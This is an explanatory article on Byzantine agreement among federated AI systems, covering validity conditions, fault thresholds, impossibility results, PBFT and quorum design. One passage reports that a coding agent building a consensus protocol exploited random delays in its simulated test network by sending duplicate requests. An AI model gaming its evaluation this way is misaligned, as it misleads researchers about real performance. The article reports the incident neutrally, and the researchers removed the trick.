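# Byzantine-tolerant agreement among federated AI systems: thresholds, isolated minorities and wrong majorities

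## What it means for separate AI systems to agree

Byzantine agreement is the problem of getting several computers to agree on one value when some of them may be broken or deliberately sending false information. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) posed it for processors that can communicate only by sending one another messages, where an unknown few of the processors may be faulty. The same problem arises when separate organisations run AI systems that have to share something, such as a trained model, a record, a plan or a verdict.

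Suppose a vaccine manufacturer, a trucking company, a warehouse and a hospital each run an AI system, and each system keeps its own copy of a shared record of every shipment. The systems still have to record whether today's vaccine shipment stayed cold the whole way. Each system uses its data to decide yes or no, and exchanges messages with the other three. At the end, all four copies should show the same answer. Each system is called a *node*, and the four together are a *federation*, a set of nodes that are run by separate parties and maintain a shared state no single party controls. The *protocol* is the set of rules for who sends what to whom and when a node may record its answer.

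The shipment record is a replicated decision system. Several machines hold copies of the same state and apply the same decisions to it in the same order, so the copies never diverge. Databases and flight-control computers worked this way long before anyone added AI to such systems.

Federated learning trains one model on data that its owners will not pool. A server sends the current model to the participants, or clients, such as hospitals that each hold their own patients' scans. Each client trains the model for a while on its own data and sends back only its *update*, the change in the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The server combines the updates, most simply by averaging them with more weight for clients that have more data, and sends out the new model for another round. The scans never leave the hospitals, so the server cannot look at them to see whether an update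 is sound. If the server is honest, all clients receive the same model, and the difficulty is to keep a bad update from spoiling it. Clients that do not trust any one server must also agree on the combined model among themselves.

Language-model agents are programs in which a language model chooses the next action. Several agents can work on a question together by exchanging messages in ordinary sentences, such as when they review a piece of code and have to return one verdict. Each agent's answer can be any text, and the number of possible answers greatly affects what a protocol can guarantee.

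### Faulty nodes and honest ones

In a *crash fault*, the mildest kind, a node stops and does not resume. In a *Byzantine fault*, a node may behave in any way, including falling silent, sending false messages, or working with other faulty nodes. The name comes from an allegory by Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in which generals around a city must adopt a common plan although some of them are traitors. A software bug or a damaged memory chip can also cause a Byzantine fault, without any malice.

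The most troublesome form is *equivocation*, which means sending conflicting messages to different nodes. The trucking company's node might send "yes, it stayed cold" to the manufacturer and "no" to the hospital. Each message looks normal to its recipient, so the manufacturer and the hospital may end up with different records unless they compare what they received. Even then, each must rely on the other's report of what the trucking company sent.

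An *honest node* is one that follows the protocol. This is narrower than the everyday meaning of "honest" because it concerns only conduct. If the hospital's system misreads a temperature file, concludes "yes" and reports "yes" to all the others, it is still an honest node even though its answer is wrong.

Protocols aim for three guarantees. *Consistency* means that no two honest nodes decide differently. Most of the literature calls this agreement or safety, but Liang and Vaidya (2011) call it consistency in *New Efficient Error-Free Multi-Valued Consensus with Byzantine Failures*, which avoids confusion with AI safety. *Liveness* means that the honest nodes eventually reach a decision. Civit, Gilbert and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Validity of Consensus* that a protocol can satisfy both guarantees by having every node decide the same preset value. For example, four systems could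 write "yes" for every shipment without exchanging any messages. *Validity* rules this out by tying the decision to the honest nodes' inputs.

### How long a message may take

Whether a protocol can deliver all three depends on the network. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) sets out the standard division. A *synchronous* system has known upper limits on how long a message takes to arrive and how much the nodes' speeds can differ. If a message takes at most one second, and the warehouse's node was due to send its answer two seconds ago but nothing has arrived, the node is faulty and the others can go on without it.

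An *asynchronous* system has no such limits. Messages between honest nodes arrive eventually, but the other nodes can't tell a crashed node from a slow one. If the other three wait for the warehouse, they may wait forever, but if they go on without it, they may leave out an honest node. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in 1985 that no deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement in such a network if even one node may crash. Protocols for asynchronous networks get round this by making random choices, and guarantee only that the probability of remaining undecided shrinks towards zero.

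*Partial synchrony* lies between the two. In one of Dwork and colleagues' versions, the limits exist but nobody knows them in advance. Many modern systems use a different version, in which a message sent at time *t* arrives by max(*t*, GST) + Δ (Abraham, Efron and colleagues, 2025, *Partial Synchrony variants*). GST, the global stabilisation time, is the unknown moment from which message delays are limited, and Δ is the longest delay after that. A message sent before GST may be late, but it still arrives by GST + Δ.

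Designers of protocols for partial synchrony usually guarantee consistency unconditionally but liveness only after the global stabilization time (GST), as the distributed computing blog Decentralized Thoughts (2019) explains. During an outage, the entry for the vaccine shipment may therefore stay open for hours, but no two honest nodes will ever close it with different answers. That tradeoff seems right for a medical record, but a system that has to act within seconds may not be able to wait.

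### What validity requires

The usual validity condition requires that if all honest nodes start with the same value, every honest node decides that value. If they start with different values, the condition allows any decision.

Civit and colleagues generalize the idea by defining a validity condition as a function. It takes the list of honest nodes with their starting values and returns the set of decisions that are admissible for that list. The usual condition returns only *v* if every node on the list starts with *v*, and the set of all values otherwise. The function does not take any other input, such as the temperature in the truck.

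Suppose the truck's data logger has drifted and recorded 5 °C on a day when the vaccine reached 12 °C. All four AI systems read the logger's file and start with "yes, it stayed cold", so a correct protocol must enter "yes". Entering "no" would match the facts but violate the protocol's specification. Similarly, the conditions Lamport and colleagues set for their generals in 1982 require all loyal lieutenants to obey the same order and, if the commander is loyal, to obey the order the commander sent. The conditions do not require the order to be a good one. Separate AI systems can also start from the same falsehood in several ways other than sharing a data file.

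The condition also determines the answer in a case where the honest nodes start with different values. Suppose the hospital has its own thermometer in the crate, so its node correctly starts with "no" while the other three start with "yes". All four nodes are honest, and all four must decide "yes". This is because the protocol has to tolerate one Byzantine node, and the hospital's node could be Byzantine yet behave just like an honest node that started with "no". The three honest nodes would then all have started with "yes", so the condition would require them to decide "yes". They receive the same messages whether or not the hospital's node is honest, so they must decide "yes" either way. If the hospital's node is honest, consistency requires it to write "yes" as well.

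The argument generalizes to any protocol with *n* nodes that must tolerate *f* Byzantine ones. Whenever *n* − *f* nodes start with the same value, the protocol must choose that value, even if the remaining *f* nodes are honest and no matter how good their evidence is. In the four-node case, a lone dissenter with the right value therefore loses even when every node follows the protocol. A better protocol would not help, because any protocol that let the dissenter win would also let a single Byzantine node overturn three honest ones. Much of Civit and colleagues' analysis uses the same method of comparing two situations that a node cannot tell apart.

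### Stronger conditions and what they cost

For yes-or-no questions, the usual condition is about as strong as a condition of this kind can be. If the honest nodes are split, each of the two answers is some honest node's answer, so a faulty node cannot introduce one of its own. This protection is lost when there are more than two possible values. Suppose the entry records the highest temperature during the trip. The manufacturer, the warehouse and the hospital are honest and start with 4.8, 5.0 and 5.1 °C, while the trucking company's faulty node sends 2.0 °C. Because the three honest values differ, the usual condition permits a result of 2.0 °C, or even 40 °C. Constantinescu, Dufay and colleagues make the same point in *Validity in Network-Agnostic Byzantine Agreement* with the temperature of a room, where ordinary measurement error is enough to make the honest values differ, so that the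 condition no longer applies.

*Strong validity* closes the gap by requiring the decision to be some honest node's starting value. (These names vary in the literature. Civit and colleagues use "Strong Validity" for the usual condition and call the stricter one "Correct-Proposal Validity"; their "Weak Validity" applies only when every node is honest.) Neiger (1993) found in *Distributed Consensus Revisited* that the number of correct processors needed for strong validity depends on how many values are possible. Xu, Li and colleagues (2023) state the result in *Exact Fault-Tolerant Consensus with Voting Validity*: with *m* possible values, no protocol can succeed if *n* ≤ *mf*.

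An example with four nodes, one possible fault and four possible values shows why. The entry might record what to do with the shipment (release, hold, retest or destroy), with each node starting with a different value. Whatever the protocol decides, exactly one node started with that value, and that node may be faulty. The same argument applies to larger systems whenever the nodes can be divided into *m* groups of at most *f*, each starting with a different value, because the nodes that started with the chosen value may all be faulty. York University's *Exercise #6* (2008), a problem set for a course on distributed computing, asks students to prove the impossibility for 13 nodes, 3 faults and 5 values. The groups there have 3, 3, 3, 2 and 2 members. Thirteen nodes are enough for the usual condition with 3 faults, but strong validity over 5 values requires at least 16.

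In a synchronous network without digital signatures, strong validity requires *n* > max(3, *m*)*f*, where *n* is the number of nodes, *f* the number of faulty ones and *m* the number of possible values. The 3 applies because agreement without signatures needs more than three nodes for every faulty one, even when there are only two values. With signatures, which let a node prove to others who originally sent a message, the requirement is *n* > *mf*. *Convex Consensus with Asynchronous Fallback* (Constantinescu, Ghinea and colleagues, 2024) reports that an asynchronous network requires *n* > (*m* + 1)*f*. Four nodes with one fault can therefore have strong validity over three values in a synchronous network, but only two in an asynchronous one. A temperature between 0 and 20 °C, to the nearest tenth of a degree, has 201 possible values, so tolerating one fault would take 202 nodes in a synchronous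 network. Agents that answer in free text have too many possible answers to achieve strong validity.

Other conditions avoid this drawback by guaranteeing less. *Intrusion tolerance* lets the nodes decide on either an honest node's value or a special symbol meaning that they found none, so the shipment entry might read "unresolved". For measurements, *convex validity* is usually the better choice. It requires the decision to lie within the range of the honest nodes' values or, for lists of numbers, to be a weighted average of the honest lists. In the temperature example, any value from 4.8 to 5.1 would be valid.

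The nodes can find a safe value without identifying the faulty node. They first make sure they all have the same four numbers. Each node then leaves out one number at a time and calculates the range of the other three. Without 2.0, the range is 4.8 to 5.1. Without 4.8 or without 5.0, it is 2.0 to 5.1. Without 5.1, it is 2.0 to 5.0. All four ranges overlap between 4.8 and 5.0, and any value in that overlap is safe whichever node was faulty.

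How many nodes this takes depends on the geometry of the values. On a line, if every two ranges in a finite collection overlap, then all of them share a point. In the plane, the same holds if every three convex shapes share a point, and for lists of *d* numbers the check is on every *d* + 1. The number of sets that must be checked together is the *Helly number* ω of the space. Any ω of the leave-*f*-out selections together omit at most ω*f* nodes' values, so if *n* > ω*f* they have at least one value in common. By Helly's theorem, all the selections then share a point. *General Convex Agreement with Near-Optimal Communication* (Dufay, Ghinea and Paramonov, 2026) gives *n* > max(3, ω)*f* as the exact requirement for synchronous networks without signatures. Strong validity is the special case in which no value lies "between" any others and ω equals *m*.

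Dufay and colleagues list combining model updates in federated learning as one use of convex agreement. But an update is a list of *d* numbers, and *d* may be a million or more, so the full guarantee could require more than a million clients for each faulty one. A weaker variant requires only that each parameter be within the honest range for that parameter. This keeps ω at 2 for any *d*, but the result may be a combination of parameter values that no average of honest updates could produce.

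Xu and colleagues use *voting validity* to mean that the nodes agree on the most common answer among the honest ones, and they show that a few faulty nodes can defeat it. In their example, seven honest nodes start with 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3, so 0 is the most common honest value. Three Byzantine nodes then vote for 1, which gives 1 five votes and 0 three. No protocol can guarantee the most common honest value if its lead over the runner-up is no larger than the number of faults to tolerate, because the faulty nodes can erase that lead by voting for the runner-up.

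All these conditions compare the decision with honest nodes' inputs. Blockchain designers often add *external validity*, which requires the decision to pass a fixed test that every node can run, such as checking that nobody spends the same coin twice. Such a test is very useful where one exists, but no computation on the four systems' messages can determine how warm the truck actually was.

A protocol can guarantee that the honest nodes all hold the same answer for the shipment entry, provided few enough nodes are faulty and the network behaves as assumed. Whether that answer is right depends on the logger, on whether anyone else had a thermometer in the crate, and on what the other nodes did with a reading that contradicted their own.

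## Why fewer than a third of the nodes may be faulty

A system of *n* nodes can withstand *f* Byzantine ones only if *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1. Three nodes cannot withstand any, four can withstand one, seven can withstand two, and ten can withstand three. The bound applies to synchronous networks without digital signatures, and to partially synchronous and asynchronous networks with or without them.

The bound came from SIFT, a NASA-sponsored project of the late 1970s at SRI International, a research institute in California. The engineers wanted to build a reliable computer out of several ordinary ones that exchanged messages, but nobody knew how many were needed to outvote a given number of faulty ones. Robert Shostak found an algorithm for four computers and one fault, Marshall Pease extended it to any number of faults, and the two published the results with Leslie Lamport in 1980. *The Byzantine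 Generals Problem* (1982) gave the problem its new name, which Lamport recalls in a note on the paper as the main reason for writing it. A new paper also needed new results, so Lamport added a simpler account of the general algorithm.

### Three generals and one traitor

The 1982 paper reduces the problem to a single sender. A commander sends an order, "attack" or "retreat", to some lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, they must obey the one the commander sent. In a group where everyone has a vote, each member can take one turn as commander, sending its vote as the order. All loyal members then hold the same list of votes and can apply the same rule to it.

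Suppose a commander has two lieutenants, and one of the three is a traitor. They send oral messages, so a recipient knows who is speaking but cannot prove to anyone else what the speaker said.

Suppose first that the commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack. Lieutenant 2 is the traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the commander said "retreat". Lieutenant 1 now has "attack" from the commander and a report of "retreat" from Lieutenant 2. Because the commander is loyal, Lieutenant 1 has to attack.

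Now suppose the commander is the traitor and sends "attack" to Lieutenant 1 and "retreat" to Lieutenant 2. The lieutenants truthfully tell each other what they heard. Lieutenant 1 has received the same two messages as before, and so has to attack again. Lieutenant 2 has received "retreat" from the commander and a report of "attack" from Lieutenant 1. The same messages would arrive if a loyal commander had ordered a retreat and Lieutenant 1 were lying, so Lieutenant 2 has to retreat while the other loyal lieutenant attacks. More rounds of messages do not help, because a traitor who lies consistently can keep the cases looking alike.

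Lamport and colleagues tell readers to be very suspicious of such informal arguments because they had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. The rigorous proof is in the 1980 paper.

The three-general result extends to larger groups. Suppose an algorithm let six generals reach agreement despite two traitors. Three generals could then run it by each simulating two of the six. One traitor among the three would control only two of the simulated generals, which the algorithm tolerates, so the three would reach agreement. But three generals cannot reach agreement when one is a traitor, so no such algorithm exists. The same argument rules out an algorithm for 3*f* generals with *f* traitors, for any *f*.

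Accepting approximate agreement does not reduce the number of nodes needed either. Suppose the lieutenants only have to attack within ten minutes of one another, and within ten minutes of the time a loyal commander gives. If three generals could manage that, the commander could use one o'clock to mean "attack" and two o'clock to mean "retreat". A lieutenant who settled on 1:10 or earlier would choose to attack, and one who settled on 1:50 or later would choose to retreat. A lieutenant with a time in between would ask the other and copy that decision, or retreat if the other was undecided too. Two loyal lieutenants' times would be at most ten minutes apart, so one couldn't choose to attack while the other chose to retreat. The generals would then have solved the exact problem, which is impossible. Federations that need only roughly equal temperature readings therefore still need four nodes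 to withstand one fault.

With a fourth general, the lieutenants can vote. The commander sends an order to three lieutenants, each passes it on to the other two, and each takes the majority of the three values received. If one lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant has the commander's message, one truthful report and at most one lie, so the majority value is the commander's order. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and report truthfully, so they have the same three values and reach the same result, with "retreat" as the default if there is no majority.

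To withstand more traitors, each lieutenant passes on the order by acting as commander in a smaller run of the same algorithm. The number of messages grows quickly. With two traitors among seven generals, the last round alone takes up to 120 messages for a single order, and with three among ten it takes up to 3,024. The algorithm needs *f* + 1 rounds to withstand *f* traitors, and Fischer and Lynch proved that no algorithm can always finish in fewer.

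### What signatures change

Three generals can reach agreement with one traitor among them if they use digital signatures, which let a general prove what another said. If the commander is loyal, the treacherous Lieutenant 2 can't invent a "retreat" order, because it would need the commander's signature. If the commander signs "attack" for one lieutenant and "retreat" for the other, the lieutenants exchange the orders and both hold proof of the treachery. They then apply the same fixed rule to the orders, such as retreating if they differ.

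The signed algorithm works for any number of traitors. Each lieutenant who receives a new order adds a signature and passes it on, until the order carries *f* + 1 signatures. At least one of those signers must be loyal, and a loyal signer has already made sure that everyone gets the order.

That is what distributing one commander's order requires. When every node starts with its own answer, the usual validity condition still requires an honest majority, *n* > 2*f*. Suppose two of four nodes start with "yes" and two with "no", and either pair may be faulty. The first pair has to decide "yes" in case the other pair is lying. The second has to decide "no" for the same reason, so the nodes disagree if all four are honest.

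The signed algorithm also depends on a deadline. A lieutenant who holds one signed order can act only after ruling out a second order that is still on its way. Lamport and colleagues calculate that a node should wait until *T*₀ + *k*(*μ* + *τ*) for a message with *k* signatures, where *T*₀ is the time the commander starts, *μ* is the longest time a message can take to produce and deliver, and *τ* is the largest difference between two honest nodes' clocks.

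### Silence and lies together

In a partially synchronous network, the nodes can't set a reliable deadline, so agreement again requires more than three nodes per fault, even with signatures. Suppose only the hospital, the warehouse and the trucking company share the shipment record. The hospital starts with "yes" and the warehouse with "no", and the network delays all messages between them. The trucking company's faulty node sends a signed "yes" to the hospital and a signed "no" to the warehouse.

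To the hospital, this looks the same as a case in which the warehouse has crashed and the trucking company is honest. In that case both working nodes started with "yes", so the hospital has to enter "yes" without waiting any longer. By the same reasoning, the warehouse enters "no". When their messages to each other arrive, the two nodes can prove that the trucking company signed both answers, but they have already closed the entry.

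*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) gives the general argument for *n* nodes, of which up to *f* may be faulty. A node must be able to proceed after hearing from *n* − *f* nodes, since the other *f* may have crashed. But those *f* may instead be honest and slow, in which case *f* of the nodes that did reply may be lying. The remaining *n* − 2*f* honest replies must outnumber the *f* false ones, so *n* − 2*f* > *f*, or *n* > 3*f*.

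The bound allows for *f* silent nodes and *f* lying ones at the same time, and requires at least *f* + 1 truthful messages to be left over. If faulty nodes could only crash, 2*f* + 1 nodes would be enough. "Truthful" here means only that a node reports what it holds, as all four nodes did when they relied on the drifted logger. The count does not involve the chance that any node is right, so it does not show that an answer backed by two thirds of the nodes is probably right, though people sometimes read it that way.

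Designers have to assume a value for *f*. Castro and Liskov warn in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* (2002) that replication brings little benefit when the nodes' failures are strongly correlated. If each of four nodes is faulty on one day in a hundred, independently of the others, two or more are faulty on the same day about once in 1,700 days. If one software error strikes all four together, the system breaks down once in a hundred days, as often as a single node would. Castro and Liskov therefore recommend giving the nodes different administrators, locations and configurations, and different software where possible.

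### Why an undecided vote can stay undecided

*Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) shows that no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision in an asynchronous network if even one node may crash. The result holds even when no node lies, the network delivers every message exactly once, and only one node has to eventually decide.

The proof tracks whether the outcome is *open*, meaning that the nodes could still reach either "yes" or "no" depending on the order in which messages arrive.

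Some starting positions must be open. If all four nodes of the shipment record start with "yes", the outcome is "yes", and if all four start with "no", it is "no". Suppose the inputs change from "yes" to "no" one node at a time. If every position had a fixed outcome, two neighbouring positions, differing only in one node's input, say the hospital's, would have opposite outcomes. But the hospital's node may crash before it sends anything. The other three nodes then receive the same messages in both positions and must reach the same decision, so at least one of the two positions must be open.

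Next, Fischer and colleagues show that an open outcome can always stay open. Suppose a message is waiting for the hospital, and every way of delivering it would settle the outcome. There would then be a point where delivering the message immediately leads to one answer and delivering it just after some other event leads to the opposite answer. If the other event happens at a different node, the two events do not affect each other, so the system ends up in the same state in either order, which contradicts the opposite answers. If both happen at the hospital, its node could stop responding at that moment, and the remaining three would have to decide without it. Once the hospital resumed, their decision would have to be compatible with both answers, which is also a contradiction. Some order of events therefore delivers the message and leaves the outcome open.

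Repeating this step for each waiting message in turn produces an endless run in which every node keeps working, every message arrives and no node decides. The possibility of a crash is enough to cause this, even though none occurs, because it prevents the nodes from waiting until they have heard from everyone.

Fischer and colleagues suggest two ways to get around their impossibility result, which are to make more realistic assumptions about timing or to weaken the guarantee that the protocol finishes. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer took the first approach and designed protocols for partial synchrony. Randomized protocols take the second. In Michael Ben-Or's 1983 protocol, undecided nodes flip coins until enough of the results happen to match. Nobody can plan message delays around future coin flips, so the probability of never deciding is zero. When each node flips its own coin, the chance that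 all of them match halves with each added node. Later protocols use cryptography to give all nodes one shared, unpredictable coin, which makes the expected number of rounds constant.

### Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance with four nodes

Castro and Liskov published the Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance (PBFT) protocol in 1999. Two earlier systems, Rampart and SecureRing, relied on limits on message delay for both consistency and progress. Castro and Liskov considered this dangerous because slowing down a node is generally easier than taking control of it, and an attacker could slow down honest nodes until the others took them for faulty and excluded them. PBFT relies on timing only for progress (liveness).

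The nodes agree on a numbered sequence of requests and all carry them out in order. One node, the leader, proposes each request's number. Suppose the manufacturer's node leads the four that keep the shipment record, and two requests have come in, "release" and "hold for testing". If "release" is given the next free entry, 57, the vaccine leaves the warehouse before the hold applies.

In the *pre-prepare* phase, the leader assigns entry 57 to one of the requests and sends the other three nodes a signed message with the assignment. A node accepts the message only if it has not already accepted a different request for entry 57 from this leader, so the leader cannot change a proposal that a node has accepted. The leader can still send "release" to the trucking company and "hold" to the warehouse and the hospital.

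The *prepare* phase deals with that by having each node that accepted a proposal tell all the others which request it accepted. A request counts as *prepared* at a node that holds the leader's proposal and matching prepare messages from two nodes other than the leader, one of which may be its own. The warehouse and the hospital receive each other's messages for "hold", so "hold" becomes prepared at both. The trucking company has the leader's proposal and its own message for "release", but no matching message from another node, so it cannot go further. Each prepared request is backed by three of the four nodes. Any two groups of three share at least two nodes, at least one of which is honest. An honest node backs only one request for entry 57, so two different requests cannot both become prepared. If the leader sends each of the other three nodes a different proposal, nothing becomes prepared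 and the entry stays open until the leader is replaced.

A node cannot yet safely carry out the request. Suppose the hospital does, but its prepare message to the warehouse is delayed, so that "hold" is prepared only at the hospital. The nodes then change leaders. The new leader can wait for only three reports, since one node may have crashed, and these might come from the manufacturer, the trucking company and the warehouse. The manufacturer's faulty node withholds its information, and the other two have nothing prepared. The new leader can then assign entry 57 to "release", although the hospital has already written "hold".

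The *commit* phase prevents this. Once a request is prepared at a node, that node sends a commit message to the others. It carries out the request only when it has three commits, including its own. At least two of these come from honest nodes at which the request is prepared. Any three reports to a new leader leave out only one node, so they include a report from at least one of those two honest nodes. Each node that carries out the request then replies to the sender, which accepts a result once two nodes have reported it, since at least one of them must be honest.

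The change of leader, which Castro and Liskov call a *view change*, starts when a node has waited too long for a request to go through. The node stops accepting the old leader's proposals and sends out the signed proposals and prepare messages that prove which requests it has prepared. The next node in a fixed order becomes leader. It collects three such reports, counting its own, and sends them to everyone along with its new proposals. If a report proves that "hold" was prepared for entry 57, the new leader has to propose it for that entry again. The other nodes work out the proposals from the same reports and reject a leader that left something out. An entry with no prepared request gets an empty one, so the numbering has no gaps.

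One faulty node cannot force a change of leader by complaining, because a change requires complaints from two nodes. Each failed change doubles the waiting time before the next, so the nodes eventually wait long enough for an honest leader to finish, unless delays keep growing just as fast.

This protects the record against a leader that sends different proposals to different nodes, but not against one that sends the same false value to everyone. Castro and Liskov give the example of the time at which a user last changed a file. The four nodes' clocks differ slightly, so the leader has to propose one time for all of them, which may be wrong. The other nodes then need to check it with a fixed test that uses only the data they share. Alternatively, the leader can collect values from three nodes and have everyone take the median, which lies between two honest values if only one of the three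 is false. An AI model that chooses its output partly at random raises the same difficulty, since four copies could produce four different outputs. One output has to be proposed through the protocol, and the other nodes need a way to judge it.

To show that the protocol was practical, Castro and Liskov built a file system on it that ran 3% slower than the standard one on their benchmark. That first version did not include the change of leader. In the 2002 article's tests with four and seven nodes, the file system ranged from 2% faster to 24% slower than ordinary ones.

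PBFT works well for a handful of nodes, but every node sends its prepares and commits to every other, so the number of signatures or authentication codes grows with *n*². A change of leader takes on the order of *n*³. *HotStuff* (Yin, Malkhi and colleagues, 2018) reduced both to the order of *n*. Nodes send their votes only to the leader, which combines *n* − *f* of them into a single *threshold signature* and sends that to everyone as proof of the vote. With a hundred nodes, this reduces a change of leader from about a million signatures to a few hundred. HotStuff needs an extra round of voting, but that round lets a new leader build on the most recent proof it has without passing on what all the others reported. The blockchain protocols Tendermint and Casper also had simple leader changes, but their leaders had to wait out the longest expected delay, while a HotStuff leader can go ahead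 after *n* − *f* replies.

### Flawed protocols and forged signatures

These guarantees hold only if the protocol is correct, and some published protocols are not. Yin and colleagues mention Zyzzyva, a faster relative of PBFT. Other researchers later found that its honest nodes could diverge.

AI agents can now find such errors. In *The End of Consensus Research?*, Burgelin, Guerraoui and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent a library of known designs, a testing framework and tools for writing computer-checked proofs in Lean. In about 24 hours, and for roughly $200 of computing, the agent designed, built and verified a new protocol. Its average response time was 12.2% lower than the fastest existing protocol's when half the requests were writes, and 33.3% lower when 5% were. The protocol handles only crash faults, with *n* = 2*f* + 1, so it does not protect against a node that lies.

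While formalizing existing protocols for comparison, the system also exposed four previously unreported flaws. Two were in optimizations from the paper *EPaxos Revisited* and allowed nodes to carry out conflicting commands in opposite orders. The other two were in the Bodega protocol. In one, a node could answer a read with a newly written value, and the leader would then answer a second read as if the value had not been written. These protocols, too, are designed to tolerate crashes, and the flaws appear even when every node is honest.

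Burgelin and colleagues answer no to the question in their title. Lean checks a proof against a formal description of the protocol, and a person must still check that the description matches the protocol as built. The researchers' proofs also cover consistency but not liveness. During the search, the agent sent duplicate requests over two connections to exploit random delays in the simulated network. This gain came from the test setup, and the researchers removed the trick.

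The same method works for Byzantine faults. *Hydrozoan* (2026) presents two protocols for networks with both Byzantine and crashed nodes, and its AI-generated Lean proofs cover liveness as well. People have to check only the definitions and theorem statements, because Lean checks the proofs.

A correct protocol may still depend on signatures that nobody can forge. If the trucking company's node could sign as the warehouse and the hospital, it could produce three votes for any request by itself, and adding more nodes would not help. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers, though no production system was affected. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects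 the internet. They named no algorithms, so the public does not know whether any signature schemes are affected. They said that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and that the US government's post-quantum standards do not share them.

Protocols depend on signatures to different degrees. If signatures failed, the algorithm for three generals would stop working, since a traitor could forge a second order from a loyal commander. The algorithm for four generals uses no signatures and needs only a reliable way to tell who sent each message. The 2002 version of PBFT replaces signatures with codes based on secret keys that each pair of nodes shares. It still uses public-key cryptography to exchange those keys, but Castro and Liskov note that the protocol could run on any channels that reliably identify the sender.

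## How large a quorum should be, and who chooses it

A *quorum* is a set of nodes large enough for its matching votes to settle a decision, and the *quorum threshold*, *q*, is the number of votes required. With four nodes, for example, PBFT requires three matching votes. A higher threshold makes it harder for nodes that send conflicting votes to get two different answers settled, but easier for silent nodes to prevent any decision.

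Suppose six more organisations join the shipment record, so that it has ten nodes. In a system of *n* nodes where a quorum is *q* nodes, any two quorums share at least 2*q* − *n* nodes, because there are only *n* nodes to fill their 2*q* places. If one quorum settled "release" for an entry and another settled "hold", all the shared nodes would have to be faulty, since an honest node does not vote for both. That cannot happen if at most 2*q* − *n* − 1 nodes are Byzantine. (After a change of leader an honest node may vote again, but only under rules that rely on the same overlap.) Progress requires *q* nodes to answer, so at most *n* − *q* may be silent. *The Stellar Consensus Protocol* (Mazières, 2015) gives both formulas. For ten nodes they work out as follows.

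| Quorum threshold *q* | Nodes that any two quorums share, at least | Byzantine nodes that consistency survives | Silent nodes that progress survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| 9 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 0 |

Each vote added to the quorum lets the system tolerate two more lying nodes but one fewer silent node. The number of liars tolerated (third column) plus twice the number of silent nodes tolerated (fourth column) is always *n* − 1, which is nine here, so only adding nodes can improve both. A Byzantine node can lie or stay silent, so the system can tolerate only *f* Byzantine nodes, where *f* is the smaller of the two numbers. It is largest at *q* = 7, where *f* = 3 and *n* = 3*f* + 1.

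People often give the threshold as 2*f* + 1, which is reliable only when *n* is exactly 3*f* + 1. *Formal Verification of Blockchain Nonforking in DAG-Based BFT Consensus with Dynamic Stake* (2025) uses *n* − *f* instead. For example, twelve nodes can withstand three faults, but two groups of seven (2*f* + 1) may share only two nodes, both of which could be faulty. Two groups of nine (*n* − *f*) share at least six nodes, of which at most three are faulty.

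A bare majority gives almost no protection against equivocation. With a threshold of six out of ten, two liars can get two conflicting answers accepted. If four honest nodes vote for "release", the other four vote for "hold", and the liars sign both, each answer has six votes. A larger federation does not help. Two majorities of 51 may share only two members among 100 nodes, so consistency survives one liar, and only one member among 101 nodes, so it survives none. Majorities work for systems whose nodes can only crash, because a crashed node does not sign conflicting votes.

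If a quorum requires unanimity, no number of lying nodes can make two honest nodes settle on different answers, but one node that is down for maintenance stops every decision. Unanimity also gives each participant a veto, so the trucking company could keep a spoiled shipment off the record by not answering.

### Loosening the single threshold

Sizing quorums by a plain count protects against any set of *f* faulty nodes, including sets that nobody expects to fail together. Dahlia Malkhi and Michael Reiter's *Byzantine Quorum Systems* (1998) instead lets the designer list the sets of nodes that might fail, then choose quorums that meet two conditions. The overlap of any two quorums must not lie entirely within a listed set, and for each listed set, at least one quorum must contain none of its nodes.

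Suppose six nodes keep the record and three of them run in the same data centre. The designer expects that either the data centre or one of the other nodes may fail, but not both. The three outside nodes can form one quorum, and the data centre's three nodes can form another with any two of the outside ones. Any two different quorums then share either two outside nodes or the data centre's three nodes and one outside node. No expected failure includes all the nodes in either overlap. Six nodes can therefore tolerate the failure of the data centre's three, whereas a rule based only on the number of failures would require ten nodes to tolerate three. The guarantee no longer holds if the data centre and an outside node fail together.

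Everyone who uses the system must still rely on the same quorums. *Flexible Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Malkhi, Nayak and Ren, 2019) instead lets users of one system make different assumptions about how many nodes are faulty. In its protocol, nodes vote in two rounds, much as in PBFT, and a request in the ten-node record needs seven first-round votes to become prepared. But the nodes never declare an entry final. Each user looks at the votes and decides how many to require in both rounds.

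A user who requires seven votes out of ten has the usual protection against three liars and three silent nodes. Requiring eight votes protects the user against four liars, because any eight nodes and any seven share at least five, but tolerates only two silent nodes. Requiring nine protects against five liars and tolerates one silent node. Each extra vote adds protection against only one more liar, rather than two, because the nodes' own threshold stays at seven.

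The administrator picks the nodes' threshold, and each user picks their own. Malkhi and colleagues suggest that someone might require more votes for a $1 million payment than for a $5 one, since more nodes may be willing to collude over the larger sum. In the shipment record, the hospital could wait for nine votes before giving anyone the vaccine, while the trucking company sends its invoice after seven. Users whose assumptions are correct always end up with the same value. A user whose assumptions are wrong may have to undo a decision, and an injection, unlike an invoice, can't be undone.

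A user may also rely on time rather than extra votes. The protocol then treats an entry as final if enough nodes report that, for twice the longest message delay, they saw neither a conflicting proposal nor a change of leader. If the nodes' threshold is two thirds, this protects the user's decisions as long as fewer than two thirds of the nodes are faulty. The protection fails if the user has underestimated the delay.

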